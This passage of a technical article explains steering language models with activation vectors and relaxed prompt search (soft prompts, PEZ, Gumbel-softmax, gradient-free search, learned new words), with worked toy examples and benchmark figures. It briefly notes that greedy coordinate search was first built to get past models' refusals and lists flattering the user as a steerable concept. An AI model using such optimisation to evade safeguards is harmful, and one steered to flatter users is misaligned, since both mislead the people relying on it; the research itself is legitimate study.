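# Continuous relaxation of prompt search for steering concepts in language models

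## Tokens, hidden states and concept directions

Continuous relaxation of prompt search is a family of techniques for making a language model express a chosen concept, such as a sentiment, style, topic or language. A language model is a neural network that continues a given text, called the prompt, piece by piece. Ordinary prompt search looks for words to put in the prompt that bring out the concept. The relaxed version looks instead for a vector, a list of numbers, which it either feeds to the model or adds to the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. Both methods steer the model, changing what it writes without changing its weights, the numbers set by training.

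### German by words, German by vector

Suppose a user asks a question in Spanish and wants the answer in German. The user can add an instruction to the prompt, such as "Respond in German" or "Antworte auf Deutsch". Someone with access to the model's internals can instead leave the question as it is and add a fixed vector to the numbers the model computes while it answers.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 70 questions in each of 32 languages, compared the two routes. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model from Meta, the English instruction scored 70.6 out of 100 for German, the German instruction 56.6 and the vector 95.4. The score combines the share of answers that an automatic classifier identifies as German with another language model's grade for how well each answer fits its question. The instructions lost points almost entirely because too few answers were in German. With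 the English instruction, answers scored 96.3 for relevance, but only 55.7% were in German. Given a Spanish question about coping with stress, the model answered in Spanish under both instructions and in German under the vector.

Llama seems to be a weak case for prompting, though. On Aya-Expanse-8B, a model of similar size with a multilingual focus, the instructions scored 98.5 and 99.1 for German, and the vector scored 96.0. The comparison also favored the vector, because the researchers searched over layers and strengths to find a good setting for it but tested only one wording of each instruction. Trying a few more wordings might have narrowed the gap on Llama.

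Still, plain instructions can fail. In an example from *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 answers a French question about helium balloons in French, although the prompt asks for German. Across a set of non-English questions with such instructions, the model used the requested language in only 33.1% of the lines it wrote. Adding a language vector alongside the instruction raised that to 93.7%. A language vector can also work without an instruction. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, added a German vector to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and got German answers to 90% of 30 English prompts with no mention of German.

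### From tokens to hidden states

To see why adding a vector can work at all, one has to follow a prompt through the model. The model first cuts the text into tokens, pieces from a fixed set that researchers call the vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For every token in the vocabulary the model stores one list of numbers, the token's embedding, and it looks up the same list wherever that token occurs. (Nothing in the arithmetic requires an input vector to come from this table; a soft prompt consists of input vectors that match no token.)

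The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, so the computation at the last word can depend on the first. A small network, the multi-layer perceptron, then transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector for one token position after a given layer is called the hidden state, or activation. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

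The important detail is that a layer does not replace the hidden state. It computes an update and adds it to what was there. Write h₀ for the embedding at some position and u₁, u₂ and so on for the updates from successive layers. The hidden state after layer 20 is then

h₂₀ = h₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … + u₂₀

This running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write it in the same form in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks. They leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that makes the actual computation slightly more complicated.

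Now add a vector v, multiplied by a number α, after layer 20. Five layers later the hidden state is

h₂₅′ = h₀ + u₁ + … + u₂₀ + αv + u₂₁′ + … + u₂₅′

The added term αv remains in the sum because each later layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it. The primes mark the updates from layers 21 to 25, which also change because these layers take the altered state as input. Those changes may reinforce the effect of αv or partly cancel it. Through attention, hidden states at later positions also draw on the altered ones, so one addition in the middle of the network can affect every later layer and every later word.

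An instruction in the prompt also works by changing hidden states, starting at the lowest layer. The tokens of "Respond in German" add their own embeddings, and attention carries their influence, layer by layer, to the position where the answer begins. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes prompting as changing where a path starts and vector steering as deflecting the path along the way.

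### Concepts as directions

A hidden state with thousands of numbers is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and adding a vector moves the point. Adding a vector can make the model produce German rather than noise only if some direction in that space corresponds to German. A concept direction is a direction along which a concept becomes stronger or weaker. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models encode concepts as such directions. As Barez and colleagues define it, the hypothesis predicts that adding a concept's direction to a hidden state shifts the model's behaviour towards the concept, and that the length of a hidden state's projection onto that direction roughly measures how strongly the concept is present.

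The idea that concepts correspond to linear directions is older than today's language models. Word embedding researchers noticed in the 2010s that the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", lands near the vector for "queen". Extending this to large networks is an extrapolation, and it does not always hold. Barez and colleagues separate a strong version of the idea, in which linear directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak one that covers only some concepts. The weak version has a good deal of support, including the success of steering itself, but they list counterexamples to the strong one, such as features that spread over several interacting subspaces and computations that depend on nonlinear transformations. Ostermann and colleagues reply, in effect, that steering does not need the strong version, because it only requires places in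 the network where an added vector has a predictable effect, and approximate linearity is enough for that.

Language is one of the easier concepts to steer. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models often represent the language of a text separately from its meaning, particularly for languages that were common in training. The states in the middle layers are more language-neutral, and information specific to the output language is concentrated in the later layers. This separation is roughly what is needed to change the language of an answer without changing what it says. Concepts such as "sarcastic" or "cautious" may not be as easy to separate from meaning.

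Some writers call such a vector a concept embedding, which is easy to confuse with a token embedding. The embedding of the token "German" is an entry in a lookup table, whereas the direction for German is a pattern in hidden states that appears when the model processes German text, most of which never mentions the word. The direction doesn't define German, and it is specific to each model. Sterz and colleagues grouped the language vectors of three models by similarity. In all three, the vectors for Spanish and Portuguese were closest together, but Llama's vector for Chinese was near the one for Japanese, while in Qwen, a Chinese model, it was near those for Hindi, Bengali and Tamil.

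The vector that researchers compute is an estimate of whatever the model uses, and it can be wrong. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, call the computed object a "concept operator" to distinguish it from what the model uses.

### Computing the vector and adding it

The simplest estimate is the difference of means. Collect texts that have the concept and texts that lack it, run both sets through the model, record the hidden states at one layer, average each set and subtract:

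v = (average hidden state with the concept) − (average hidden state without it)

Averaging is meant to cancel whatever varies from text to text, leaving the systematic difference between the two sets. When the concept is a language, this works best if the two sets have the same content. Sterz and colleagues used sentences translated into many languages and subtracted the average over all languages, which they treat as the shared content, from each language's average. When they steer from one language to another, the shared average cancels, leaving the difference between the two languages' averages.

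The steering update is a single addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α the steering strength. A positive α pushes towards the concept, a negative one away from it.

A toy model whose hidden states have only two numbers shows the arithmetic. Let two German texts give the states (5, 4) and (7, 2), and two English texts (1, 1) and (3, −1). The averages are (6, 3) and (2, 0), so the difference is v = (4, 3), which has length 5. Dividing by the length gives the unit vector (0.8, 0.6). Now take a new English prompt with the state (2, 1) and add the unit vector with strength 5:

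(2, 1) + 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (6, 4)

The projection onto the German direction v, 0.8 times the first number plus 0.6 times the second, rises from 2.2 to 7.2. The English average projects to 1.6 and the German average to 6.6. The component at right angles to v, −0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second, stays at −0.4. If language lies along v and the content of the question lies at right angles to it, the addition has changed the language without changing the content. With strength 20 the state would land at (18, 13), far from any state the four texts produced, and there is little reason to expect sensible output.

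Strengths from different experiments are hard to compare because they depend on the length of v. In the toy model, a strength of 1 on the raw difference has the same effect as a strength of 5 on the unit vector. *CLaS-Bench* scales its vectors to unit length, but the update formula in Akar doesn't include this step. The best strength also varies with depth. In the Llama experiments of *CLaS-Bench*, a strength of 1 was enough in early layers, where strong steering badly damaged the text, while the best value around layer 20 was 5. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) built a topic vector from "love" minus "hate" and a language vector from Dutch minus English, and chose strengths of 5 and 10. Steering still succeeded at only 20 to 40% of layers on average.

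### A direction that predicts need not cause

Another way to find a direction is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from hidden states whether the concept is present, and use the direction it relies on. But a direction that predicts the concept well may not steer the model effectively.

In the toy model, the second number alone separates the German texts from the English ones, since both German values (4 and 2) are higher than both English ones (1 and −1). A probe could use only this number and make no mistakes. But if the later layers determine the output language from the first number only, moving the state from (2, 1) to (2, 6) would make the probe classify the text as German while the model still wrote English.

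Real models show the same gap. In *CLaS-Bench*, probes on Llama's hidden states identified the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards. Yet steering towards Greek with a probe's direction scored 9.0, against 88.4 for the difference of means. Only 4.8% of the answers were in Greek, while their relevance stayed high at 87.9, so steering seems to have had little effect on the model. The probe's score for German was much higher, at 83.4. Some of the shortfall may come from the data, because the probes were trained on 100,000 samples per class and the difference of means used 10 million tokens per language.

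Difference-of-means directions do not always steer better than probe directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studied how a model settles conflicts between instructions, found that the difference of means separated the classes best of all the directions tried. But adding it steered the model poorly and produced repetitive text, and an average of several probes steered better.

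Barez and colleagues explain that a probe can pick up something that merely accompanies the concept, and that later layers may never use the information it finds. To address this, *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted each probe to directions that have a large effect on the rest of the network. Median steering scores rose by 118% on Gemma, 57% on Qwen and 17% on Llama, while median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of what the original probes relied on evidently helped to recognise a concept but did little to produce it.

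All of these directions come from labelled texts. One can also search for the vector v directly, by choosing a score for the output and changing v in small steps that improve it. Searching over words doesn't allow such small steps, because no token lies a tenth of the way from "Respond" to "Antworte". However, anyone can read an instruction and paste it into another model, while a vector is a list of numbers made for one layer of one network. Akar notes that a chat interface gives no way to add a vector. Michaelov and colleagues also warn that steering can push hidden states into regions the model does not normally occupy.

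## Relaxing the search over prompts

Writing an instruction that makes a model answer in German is a search problem with a simple mathematical form. Let t = (t₁, …, tₙ) be a prompt of n tokens from the vocabulary V. Take K questions q₁ to q_K with German answers a₁ to a_K, and compute the probability P that the model assigns to each answer after the prompt and the question. The loss is

L(t) = −(1/K) × [log P(a₁ | t, q₁) + … + log P(a_K | t, q_K)]

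and prompt search means finding the t in Vⁿ with the smallest loss. A prompt that makes the German answers probable has a small L. Other losses fit the same form.

Trying every prompt is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 positions, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, prompts. A computer that scored a billion of them a second would need about 10⁸⁵ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. A search also can't improve a prompt gradually by moving through the token list in small steps, because the list has no meaningful order. Zheng and Fang (2026) point out in *Beyond the Prompt* that neighbouring entries are usually unrelated pieces of text.

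### Swapping tokens with the help of gradients

The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each input number. The loss has no slope between one token and the next, but the model can compute with any input vector, so the loss does have slopes at the embedding of each token in the prompt. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on finding text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model, explains how to obtain them. Looking up a token's row in the embedding table has no derivative, but multiplying the table by a one-hot vector (a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's place) gives the same row and does have a derivative.

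Write E(w) for the embedding of token w and gⱼ for the gradient of the loss at position j. Replacing the token tⱼ with w then changes the loss by roughly

(E(w) − E(tⱼ)) · gⱼ

One run of the model, forwards and backwards, yields gⱼ. After that, a single dot product per token ranks all 50,000 possible replacements.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, built a search on this estimate. One of their targets was sentiment. They gave RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in blanks, a sentence from a film review, followed by a few "trigger" tokens and a blank. The score was the probability that RoBERTa put a word for the right label, such as "marvelous" for a positive review, in the blank. The search runs as follows:

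1. Fill the trigger positions with placeholders, run a batch of labelled reviews through the model, and compute the gradient at one trigger position.
2. Rank every token in the vocabulary by the estimate above and keep the best k (10 or 100 in these experiments).
3. Put each of the k tokens into the prompt in turn and measure the actual score on a second batch.
4. Keep the best token, go on to another position, and repeat. At the end, return the prompt that did best on held-out reviews.

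The best triggers for RoBERTa were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With them the model classified 91.4% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 85.2% for a handwritten prompt ("this movie was", then the blank). BERT, a smaller model of the same kind, scored 82.3% with its triggers and 63.2% with the handwritten prompt. Some of the gain came from the label words, which the method also chose automatically. Using three label words per class instead of one raised BERT's accuracy by about five points.

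Step 3 measures the real loss of the top candidates because the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, x and y, the prompt has one token, and the loss is 10(x − 0.6)² + (y − 0.4)². The vocabulary contains A = (0.3, 0.4), with a loss of 0.9, and B = (0.6, 1.0), with a loss of 0.36. The gradient at A is (−6, 0), so the estimated change from swapping A for B is −6 × 0.3 = −1.8. The real change is −0.54. The estimate has the right sign, but it implies a loss below zero, which is impossible. If there were also a token at (1.2, 0.4), its estimated change would be −5.4, so the estimate would favour it over B, but its real loss is 3.6, four times that of A.

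Researchers first developed greedy coordinate search to get past models' refusals, but it works for any target. It changes steps 2 to 4 by listing the best k replacements at every position, drawing a batch of random single-token swaps from these lists, measuring them all and keeping the best one. In *Direct Prompt Optimization with Continuous Representations*, Wang, Wang and Shang (2025) found it faster and more accurate than AutoPrompt. But each step computes a new gradient and discards the old ones, and on two topic-classification tasks the search almost stopped improving after about 400 steps.

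### From mixtures of tokens to free vectors

A continuous relaxation lets the optimiser leave the list of tokens, so that small steps become possible and their effects can add up. The mildest version replaces the choice of one token by a weighted mixture of all of them. At position j the model receives

zⱼ = Σ_w πⱼ(w) E(w), with πⱼ(w) = exp(θⱼ(w)) / Σ_u exp(θⱼ(u))

The second formula is the softmax function, which turns arbitrary numbers θ into positive weights that sum to one. Gradient descent can then adjust θ. For example, the vector 0.9 E(Respond) + 0.1 E(Antworte) lies a tenth of the way from the embedding of "Respond" to that of "Antworte". *Beyond Hard Masks* (2026) applies the idea to a kind of language model that refines all positions of a text over several passes, and calls the set of such mixtures the convex hull of the token embeddings.

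The optimiser may settle on a mixture spread over many tokens, which corresponds to no text. Gumbel-softmax pushes the weights towards a single token. It adds random noise to the logarithm of each weight and divides by a temperature τ before applying softmax again:

π̃(w) = exp((log π(w) + G(w)) / τ) / Σ_u exp((log π(u) + G(u)) / τ), with G(w) = −log(−log ε(w))

Here ε(w) is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. With this noise, the token with the largest value of log π(w) + G(w) is an exact random draw from the weights π. Lowering τ brings the smooth version closer to that draw. If two tokens have noisy scores of 1 and 0, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at τ = 1, and 0.99995 and 0.00005 at τ = 0.1. A common variant, the straight-through estimator, feeds the model the drawn token itself and uses a smooth function only when computing the gradient.

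Another approach lets a vector wander off the tokens but never shows it to the model. In PEZ, the method of Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, the optimiser stores a continuous vector z for each position. Each step snaps z to the nearest token embedding, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the stored vector:

z′ = the E(w) closest to z
z ← z − η ∇L(z′)

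where η is the step size. Older methods also snapped to the nearest token, but they threw away the unsnapped vector after every step. The toy example shows what that costs. Start at A with η = 0.05. The gradient (−6, 0) moves the vector to (0.6, 0.4), where the loss is zero. The nearest token is still A, at a distance of 0.3 against 0.6 for B, so the older method snaps back to A and makes the same futile move forever. It can leave A only if η is above 0.125. PEZ keeps the (0.6, 0.4), adds the same push again to reach (0.9, 0.4) and then (1.2, 0.4), and at that point B is nearer. Two steps later the snapped token flips back to A, so it pays to record the best prompt along the way.

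Experiments show the same dependence on step size. When Wen and colleagues searched for text that matched a given image, PEZ worked for step sizes from 0.001 to 100. At small step sizes, two methods that snap the prompt back to real tokens after every update did little better than a random prompt.

The loosest relaxation drops the tokens altogether:

minimise L(z₁, …, zₙ) over all vectors z₁, …, zₙ in ℝᵈ

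where d is the length of an embedding. The result is a soft prompt, and fitting one by gradient descent goes by the name of prompt tuning. It simplifies prefix tuning, which Li and Liang introduced in 2021 and which has a block of n free vectors for every layer instead of only at the input:

minimise L(Z₁, …, Z_M), where Z_m holds the n free vectors for layer m of M

A soft prompt has fewer numbers to adjust than a mixture of token embeddings, even though it can reach more points in embedding space. For a prompt with 20 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a mixture has a million weights, while a soft prompt made of vectors of length 1,024 has 20,480 numbers.

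### The relaxation gap

A relaxed search has one guarantee, and the proof is short. Every token is a mixture with all its weight on one entry, and every mixture is a vector. The sets of allowed inputs are therefore nested, with token sequences inside mixtures and mixtures inside free vectors. Let t* be the best prompt made of tokens. Its embeddings are still available in each larger set, so the minimum over a larger set cannot be worse than L(t*). Hence

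L*(free vectors) ≤ L*(mixtures) ≤ L*(tokens)

where L* is the smallest loss in each set. The relaxation gap is the difference between the best token loss and the best relaxed loss, and it is never negative. The same argument puts prefix tuning at or below soft prompts, since a soft prompt produces some vectors in every layer and prefix tuning may choose those same ones. PEZ has no gap, because the model only ever receives real tokens. It is a way of searching the original set.

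In the toy example, the best free vector is (0.6, 0.4), with a loss of 0. The best mixture of A and B has weights 2/7 and 5/7 and a loss of about 0.26. The best single token is B, with a loss of 0.36. The gap between the best token's loss and the relaxed loss is therefore 0.36 for free vectors and about 0.10 for mixtures.

Taking the nearest token, the obvious way to turn the vector back into a readable prompt, fails here. The nearest token to (0.6, 0.4) is A, which has a loss of 0.9, while B is twice as far away and has a loss of 0.36. Distance treats the two coordinates alike, but the loss is ten times as sensitive to x as to y. The gap accounts for 0.36 of A's loss, which no choice of token could have avoided, and the other 0.54 comes from choosing A instead of B.

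With one position, the cure is to measure both tokens and keep the better one. With 20 positions and two candidates each, there are already 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, and the best token at one position depends on the others because attention mixes them. Wen and colleagues built PEZ around this problem: it computes every gradient at real tokens, whereas a soft prompt that someone optimises first and rounds afterwards loses much of its performance. (Whether a soft prompt can be read back as words at all is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

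On SST-2, the film-review task from AutoPrompt, Wen and colleagues got 93.35% accuracy from a soft prompt on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model from OpenAI. Three searches over real tokens got between 87.6% and 88.3%, and the bare template with no optimised prompt got 80.8%. On AGNews, where the task is to sort news stories by topic, the soft prompt got 79.9% with four training examples per class, PEZ got 74.2% and the bare template got 58.3%. Restricting the prompt to real tokens therefore lowered accuracy by five or six points in both tests. These differences only approximate the gap in the proof, because they measure accuracy on held-out text and no search is sure to find its true optimum.

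Akar gives the most direct comparison of real tokens and free vectors for steering towards a language. The optimiser adjusted 20 free vectors, instead of choosing 20 tokens, for 150 steps to bring the model's hidden states close to a target for German. Gemma-2-2B then answered 29 of 30 test prompts in German, and Qwen3-1.7B answered 28. The same target had been harder to reach with real tokens, and Akar concludes that the discrete search was the limitation. Doubling the strength of the target reduced Qwen's score to 21 of 30, mostly because it returned empty answers, so a smaller loss doesn't help when the target itself is bad.

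Soft prompts also transfer poorly to other models, and they cannot be used at all in a model whose embeddings have a different length. Prompts made of tokens avoid this restriction. One that PEZ found on GPT-2 Large raised the accuracy of OPT-6.7B, a larger model from Meta, from 58.7% to 72.4%. Soft prompts can transfer poorly even when the lengths match. Wen and colleagues optimised prompts to match an image according to CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture, and gave the prompts to an image generator that uses the same text encoder. The generated pictures had a similarity of 0.70 to the originals with PEZ's tokens, and only 0.41 with soft prompts.

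The proof compares the best points in each set, but it doesn't show which search gets closest to its own best point. Wang and colleagues compared four searches that all produce prompts made of tokens, using GPT-2 Large and 16 training examples per class. The table gives test accuracies in percent. The first four tasks are about the sentiment of reviews, and the last two are about topics.

| Search | SST-2 | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp | DBPedia | AGNews |
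|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-snapping after every step | 85.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 | 87.1 | 46.9 | 54.3 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 83.9 | 77.7 | 79.4 | 85.0 | 50.1 | 56.2 |
| Greedy coordinate search | 87.6 | 81.6 | 84.3 | 87.9 | 67.0 | 75.9 |
| Gumbel variables with greedy acceptance | 87.4 | 81.9 | 86.1 | 88.3 | 70.8 | 76.4 |

Gumbel-softmax alone scored lower than plain token swapping on every task, by almost 20 points on AGNews. The researchers' own method, in the last row, picks a position at random, takes a gradient step on its θ, draws new noise, and accepts the change only if the resulting prompt beats the recent candidates. It scored highest on five of the six tasks, though on three of those by less than a point. The acceptance rule is the most important part of the method. Without it, on the small model OPT-350M, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 75.3% on SST-2 and from 84.0% to 68.1% on Amazon,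 although it rose slightly on IMDB, where Wang and colleagues suspect overfitting. Relaxation seems to help a token search mainly by generating candidates, which still have to be tested with real tokens.

### Searching without gradients

Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights. A provider could instead accept a soft prompt and return only the output probabilities, but the optimiser would then have to learn by trial and error. This is difficult because soft prompts have so many dimensions. For RoBERTa-Large, a prompt of fifty vectors with 1,024 numbers each has 51,200.

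Black-box tuning, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2022, searches a much smaller space:

z = z₀ + A y

z is the soft prompt written as a single list of numbers, z₀ is a fixed starting prompt, A is a fixed random matrix, and y is a list of perhaps 500 numbers. The optimiser changes only y. It draws candidates for y from a bell-shaped distribution, measures the loss of each, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the better ones. To reshape the distribution, it stores a table with a row and a column for every dimension. With 500 dimensions the table has 250,000 entries, and with 51,200 it would have 2.6 billion.

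Random projection assumes that good prompts lie close to a random low-dimensional slice of the search space. Cai, Huang and He (2026), in *Projection-Free Evolution Strategies for Continuous Prompt Search*, tested this on seven tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. They computed the gradient at 5,000 random prompts and estimated that the gradients occupy at most about 250 dimensions, a number that didn't grow in proportion to the prompt's length. They then shortened the prompt to five vectors to make searching the full space practical, and gave both searches 10,000 evaluations. The full-space search reached a lower training loss on every task, including 0.005 against 0.010 on SST-2. Gradients that occupy few dimensions therefore don't guarantee that a random slice contains the good prompts.

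Their replacement drops A and searches all the dimensions with an evolution strategy. The algorithm adds random noise to the current prompt, keeps the candidates with the lowest loss, averages them and repeats. It doesn't need a large table, but it needs a rule for how fast the size of the noise may change. Each candidate's noise size is the current size times e^(δ/c), where δ is a random number, typically around 1 in size, and c is a damping constant. The textbook value of c is the square root of twice the number of dimensions. With 51,200 dimensions, c is 320, so the noise size changes by about 0.3% at a time and the search is very slow. The researchers use 500 instead of 51,200 in this formula, which gives c ≈ 32 and changes of about 3%.

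With this adjustment, the full-space search roughly matched black-box tuning on training loss within 5,000 evaluations. It did no better on test data, scoring 86.8% on SST-2 against 88.0% for black-box tuning. The researchers attribute this to overfitting to the 16 training examples per class, so they added a loss term that rewards a high total probability on the label words, such as "great" and "terrible". With the extra term, the full-space search beat black-box tuning on all seven tasks with RoBERTa (90.4% on SST-2) and on six of seven with OPT-6.7B. However, the RoBERTa figures are the best results from five weights for the term on each task, and black-box tuning was run without it. The same term raised a different gradient-free method from 86.7% to 89.3% on SST-2, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the loss and not from dropping the projection.

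### Distributions over prompts and late rounding

Another relaxation, which has no gap, keeps a probability distribution over whole prompts and minimises the average loss of prompts drawn from it, instead of feeding the model a mixture of embeddings. This average can't be lower than the loss of the best prompt, and it equals that loss when the distribution puts all its probability on that prompt. In the toy example, with probability p on B, the average loss is 0.9(1 − p) + 0.36p, which is smallest at p = 1. The mixture of embeddings reached 0.26 because the model received a vector that was neither A nor B. However, the optimiser has to estimate the average loss and its gradient from samples.

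The optimised distribution must still be converted into a final prompt. In the simplest case in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026), the vocabulary has two symbols, 0 and 1, and only the number of 1s matters. If the optimised share of 1s in a 20-symbol prompt is 0.37, the ideal count is 7.4, so the procedure scores prompts with seven and eight 1s and keeps the better one. When order matters, it builds several sequences whose symbol-to-symbol transitions approximately match the optimised distribution and keeps the one that scores best. This rule avoids the rounding failure in the toy example, because scoring both A and B would have selected B.

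Zhou and Ou (2026), in *BayesPO*, draw samples from a distribution over real prompts and never relax the tokens. The probability of a prompt is proportional to e^(−U), where

U(t) = −log P(t) − [log P(a₁ | t, q₁) + … + log P(a_K | t, q_K)]

The first term favours prompts that read like ordinary text. The sampler proposes new tokens using the same gradient estimate as AutoPrompt, but penalizes tokens with distant embeddings, for which the estimate is least reliable. An accept-or-reject rule then corrects for the bias of the proposals. Several copies of the search run at different temperatures and swap prompts, so that a copy stuck in a poor region can get out.

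In a test on style, the sampler started from random tokens and used four English sentences with classical Chinese translations. The best of ten runs found a ten-token Chinese prompt for a small Qwen model that means "Write it as a simple ancient Chinese expression". On 24 other tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, the sampler started from prompts written by a language model and raised average accuracy from 60.0% to 63.2%. About two thirds of that gain came from one task, giving the second letter of a word, where accuracy rose from 10% to 63%. Accuracy fell on nine tasks. On one of them it dropped from 81% to 49% while U fell by more than half, because the new prompt overfitted the six training examples. The search also took about ten times as long as having a language model write and rank candidates.

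Zheng and Fang use a genetic algorithm that needs no gradients. It blends the embeddings of two parent prompts position by position, moves some positions towards random tokens, and rounds each position to the nearest token just before scoring. On 300 photographs, with about 200 seconds of computing for each method, they searched for 15 tokens that CLIP would match to the picture. Greedy coordinate search scored 0.465, AutoPrompt 0.463, the genetic algorithm 0.445 and the same algorithm working directly on tokens 0.413. PEZ came last with 0.321, so its strong results in the original experiments don't hold in every setting. In a second test, on AI-generated images, the gradient methods won when each method could try 100 candidates, and the genetic algorithm won with a population of 4,000. Blending embeddings is a reasonable substitute for gradients if scoring a prompt takes little compute.

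*Modular Prompt Optimization*, a paper from January 2026, describes how the field moved from fitting prompt vectors to searching directly in natural language, partly because people can't read a fitted vector as an instruction. Bystroński, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *LatentPrompt*, combine vectors with natural language. They represent each whole prompt as a single vector, take points roughly halfway between pairs of good prompts, and have a language model write out each point as text. Because the model writes the prompt, the method avoids errors from replacing vectors with their nearest tokens, and it scores the finished text. Starting from five prompts for judging the sentiment of financial news, one round with 15 candidates raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B from 75.4% to 78.1%. This result covers only one dataset and one round, and some of the halfway points came out as incoherent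 text.

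## Which vector is optimised and where it acts

Gradient descent can adjust any vector that enters the model's computation, so a continuous relaxation of prompt search requires choosing which vectors to optimise. A soft prompt is a block of optimised input vectors placed before the question. Other options are to optimise the embeddings of an instruction that a person has already written, the embedding of one new word, or a vector added to the hidden states. A vector added to the hidden states can be used for a single text or for every input.

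These choices differ greatly in size. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) uses Mistral 7B, an open model whose embeddings and hidden states are lists of 4,096 numbers. The counts below are for that width.

| What the optimiser adjusts | Free numbers | What the result serves |
|---|---|---|
| A soft prompt of 20 vectors | 81,920 | every input for one task |
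| The embeddings of a written 20-token prompt | 81,920 | every input for one task |
| The embedding of one new word | 4,096 | any prompt that contains the word |
| A hidden-state vector for one text | 4,096 per text | that text |
| A shared hidden-state vector | 4,096, plus one for the strength | every input |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training only small matrices added to its layers. In Mistral 7B, that means 425,984 numbers for each unit of the matrices' rank. At rank 8, which Park and colleagues used, LoRA trains 3.4 million numbers, 832 times as many as for one new word. A new word, a vector for one text and a shared vector each have about 4,096 trainable numbers, but they differ in where they act and in how many texts the same numbers have to fit.

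### Adjusting a prompt that already exists

*EmbedGrad* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from an instruction in ordinary words, whereas soft prompts often start from random numbers. It places the embeddings of the instruction's tokens before each training question and uses gradient descent to change only those embeddings, so that the correct answers become more probable. The adjusted embeddings then replace the originals before each new question.

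With a plain instruction to reason step by step and box the answer, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 14.7% of a set of maths problems. With the adjusted embeddings it solved 59.0%, and the 7B version rose from 56.2% to 65.3%. Before the adjustment, more than two thirds of the 1.5B model's failed solutions repeated a phrase until they ran out of tokens. These loops nearly disappeared afterwards, which accounts for part of its gain.

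Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on film review sentiment rose from 70.2% to 77.4%. Every accuracy reported for this task is a multiple of 1/84, so the test set probably had 84 reviews, which would make this a gain of six reviews.

Hou and colleagues argue that the adjusted prompt keeps its meaning. They compared each adjusted vector with the whole vocabulary, using inner products and a softmax, and the original token always received more than 95% of the weight. This shows only that the original token is still the best match for the vector. A prompt's accuracy can quadruple while its nearest words stay the same, which suggests that the vector no longer does what the token did.

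### One new word for a concept

Neologism learning produces something smaller that a user can place inside a sentence. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested it on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, as follows:

1. Add a word c to the vocabulary and a new entry E(c) to the embedding table. Its starting value is the embedding of an existing word unrelated to the concept, such as "accurate" or "single".
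2. For each of several hundred questions, collect an answer y⁺ that shows the concept and an answer y⁻ in the model's usual manner. For simple concepts, a stronger model wrote the y⁺ answers under a short instruction such as "Be as concise as possible."
3. Append "Give me a c answer." to each question. Call the result x.
4. Keep all the model's weights and old embeddings fixed, and adjust E(c) by gradient descent.

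The model can read the new word but cannot write it, because its output still covers only the old vocabulary.

Making y⁺ as probable as possible would be the obvious objective. Hewitt and colleagues got better results from a loss called APO-up, which also uses y⁻. Let p₀ be the model before training and p the model with the current E(c), and define

Δ⁺ = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p₀(y⁺ | x)
Δ⁻ = log p(y⁻ | x) − log p₀(y⁻ | x)

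These are the changes in log probability that training has brought about for the two answers. The loss for one question is

−log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)) − log σ(βΔ⁺), with σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

and Park and colleagues set β to 0.2. (The formula in Hewitt and colleagues has a plus sign where Park and colleagues have the minus that gives Δ⁺ − Δ⁻. Only the minus version compares the trained word with its starting point.) At the start both changes are zero and the loss is 1.39. If training raises the log probability of y⁺ by 10 and leaves y⁻ alone, the loss falls to 0.25. Suppose instead that training lowers y⁺ by 10 and y⁻ by 30. The comparison between them now looks excellent, and the first term is only 0.02, but the second term is 2.13. The word therefore can't succeed by making both answers improbable.

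Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for each of seven simple concepts on 700 questions, with three sampled answers per question, and tested it on 100 others. They measured how far the steered answers were from the usual ones, as a fraction of the distance from the usual answers to the training answers.

| Concept | Usual answers | Training answers | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 778 words | 1,512 words | 36% |
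| Short text | 787 words | 90 words | 105% |
| Single sentence | 42.9 sentences | 1.2 sentences | 98% |
| Using the word "like" | 0.3% of words | 9.0% of words | 103% |
| Flattering the user | 1.6 out of 10 | 8.5 out of 10 | 103% |
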